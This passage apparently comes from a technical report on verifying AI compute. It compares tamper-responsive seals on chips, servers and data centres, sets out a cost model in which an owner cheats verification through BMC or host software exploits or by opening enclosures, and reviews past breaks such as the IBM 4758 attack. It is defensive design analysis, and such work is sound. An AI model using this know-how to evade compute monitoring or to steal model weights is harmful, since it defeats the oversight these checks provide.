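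| Shipping container | Can keep a military site's location secret | Repairs may require taking it back to a joint inspection facility |
| Data centre | Encloses all the equipment and its outside connections | Both sides have to inspect and monitor a whole site |

Harack and colleagues call the container proposal highly speculative. They make a more practical argument for pods, which they consider a good unit for checkable claims about individual training steps or exchanges with a model, although a large model may need many pods. They also suggest leaving a gap of at least a few feet around each pod so that neighbouring equipment can't easily pick up its emissions.

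By this reasoning, an eight-GPU server is an awkward size for some rules. It contains a BMC and a host, with all their software, but fewer accelerators than a pod, so even one step of a large training run would extend beyond it. A server can be a better fit for running models, because eight GPUs are enough for many of them.

Verifiers can nest one protected area inside another. Harack and colleagues suggest placing monitored pods inside a monitored data centre, so that anyone secretly sending data out would have to defeat at least two gateways. Nesting also works against physical tampering. Petrie and Aarne note that tampering with a protected chip would probably require advanced tools such as a focused ion beam, and that a second, larger enclosure would make it harder to get those tools to the chip.

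### A cost model with assumed figures

A simple model can compare the cost of breaking the seal with that of bypassing it. The figures below are assumptions chosen to show how these costs relate, not estimates for a real product.

Suppose an owner has 10,000 accelerators, eight in each server, and wants to cheat with all of them. Opening one sealed package without triggering a response costs $5,000. Opening one sealed server costs $20,000 and gives access to all eight accelerators. A software exploit for the BMC or host costs $1 million to develop and $10 to use on each server.

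| Attack | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Open every package | 10,000 × $5,000 | $50 million |
| Open every server | 1,250 × $20,000 | $25 million |
| Use one software exploit | $1 million + 1,250 × $10 | $1.01 million |

On these figures, the larger seal halves the cost of a physical attack, as Petrie and Aarne suggest it might in their first objection. But the software attack costs about 4% as much as opening every server, so an owner who could exploit the BMC or host would have no reason to open the enclosures.

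The physical comparison depends on how much more it costs to open a server than a package. With eight accelerators in each server, the total cost of opening the whole fleet is the same for both seals when opening a server costs $40,000, eight times as much as opening a package. Above that price, the server seal protects the whole fleet better. For a rack of 72 accelerators, the break-even price would be $360,000.

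Changing the other assumptions shows when software stops being the cheaper route than opening every server.

| Assumption changed | Approximate break-even point |
|---|---|
| Number of servers the owner wants to use | 50 servers, or 400 accelerators |
| Cost of developing the exploit | $25 million |
| Number of separate exploits needed, at $1 million each | 25 |
| Chance that each $1 million attempt finds a working exploit | 4% |

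The owner could need more exploits if the verifier patched the servers often. At four rounds of patches a year, an owner who needed a new exploit after every round would need 25 in just over six years. Using different software on different servers would also raise the number, but the verifier would have to review every version. But AI tools that find flaws more cheaply would lower the cost of each exploit.

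For a thief who wants only one copy of a model's weights, physical attack becomes cheaper than the software attack. Opening one server costs $20,000, while the software attack still costs about $1 million. A strong physical seal therefore matters most when the thief needs to open only one server.

The model assumes that an owner has to open every device to cheat on a large scale, but in TEE.fail one stolen key could sign reports for other machines. If a verifier accepted any valid Intel key, an owner might defeat a fleet-wide guarantee by spending $20,000 to open one server. The verifier could prevent this by accepting only the identity keys recorded before sealing, and Chuang and colleagues recommend similar lists of approved processors. One stolen key would then let the owner impersonate only one listed machine.

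The model also shows the effect of trusting fewer parts. Suppose the accelerator's trusted firmware is smaller and more carefully reviewed, so an exploit against the accelerator itself costs $5 million, plus the same $10 per server.

| Design | Opening every enclosure | Attacking the trusted part by software | Cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package seal | $50 million | $5.01 million | $5.01 million |
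| All-trusted server | $25 million | $1.01 million | $1.01 million |
| Limited-trust server | $25 million | $5.01 million | $5.01 million |

Removing the BMC and host from the trusted part makes cheating about five times as expensive, while the size of the seal makes no difference. The size would start to matter if the accelerator exploit cost more than about $25 million. At that point, a designer could seal both the server and each package inside it. Opening every server and then every package would cost $75 million if the two costs were additive.

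The model's largest omission is the risk of being caught. Including that risk would make the software route look even more attractive to a covert owner than it does on price alone.

### Sealed machines that already exist

The IBM 4758 was a security card that banks used to protect encryption keys. Its enclosure erased the keys if someone broke in, and the card held the highest rating under an earlier version of FIPS 140. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge showed that they could extract keys from it without opening the enclosure.

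Bond and Clayton attacked the card through its ordinary command interface. IBM's key-management software let a user with certain privileges combine commands in a way its designers hadn't anticipated, which exposed strong keys through weaker ones. The two researchers did the remaining key search on a programmable-chip board that cost about $1,000. IBM later changed the software. The card's top rating had covered its hardware and start-up code, but not the key-management software.

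The 4758 was much smaller and simpler than an AI server. Limited-trust designs could also fail the way it did, because a guarantee processor would accept commands from people who might want to cheat. Reviewers have to look for coding errors in each command and examine what someone can achieve by combining permitted commands.

More recent devices have a better public record. The four devices that held the top FIPS 140 rating in 2025 came from IBM and Private Machines. Petrie and Aarne found no public reports of a break in any of them, but also little public information about how the enclosures work.

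Private Machines is the closer precedent because it seals a whole server. Its product is evidence that a tamper-responsive enclosure can hold a general-purpose computer. It is weaker evidence that one can hold an AI server, because eight B200 GPUs alone can give off 9,600 watts of heat. The top rating also doesn't mean that every program a customer runs inside is safe, as the IBM case showed.

The current standard, FIPS 140-3, lets a manufacturer exclude a component that is inside the boundary but irrelevant to security from the requirements, if the manufacturer shows that the component can't interfere with the module's secure operation. A limited-trust server needs a very similar rule. A status light would probably be easy to exclude, but a BMC that could cause errors by changing a processor's voltage, as in PMFault, would not qualify.

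To keep the BMC out of the trusted part of the server, a designer might put a fixed voltage limit in the regulator, keep the tamper alarm on separate wiring, and make the accelerator check its own firmware. The verifier would then have to test those protections on the actual board while the BMC runs hostile software. If the BMC could still interfere, its code would have to be included in the trusted part and reviewed and patched like the rest.
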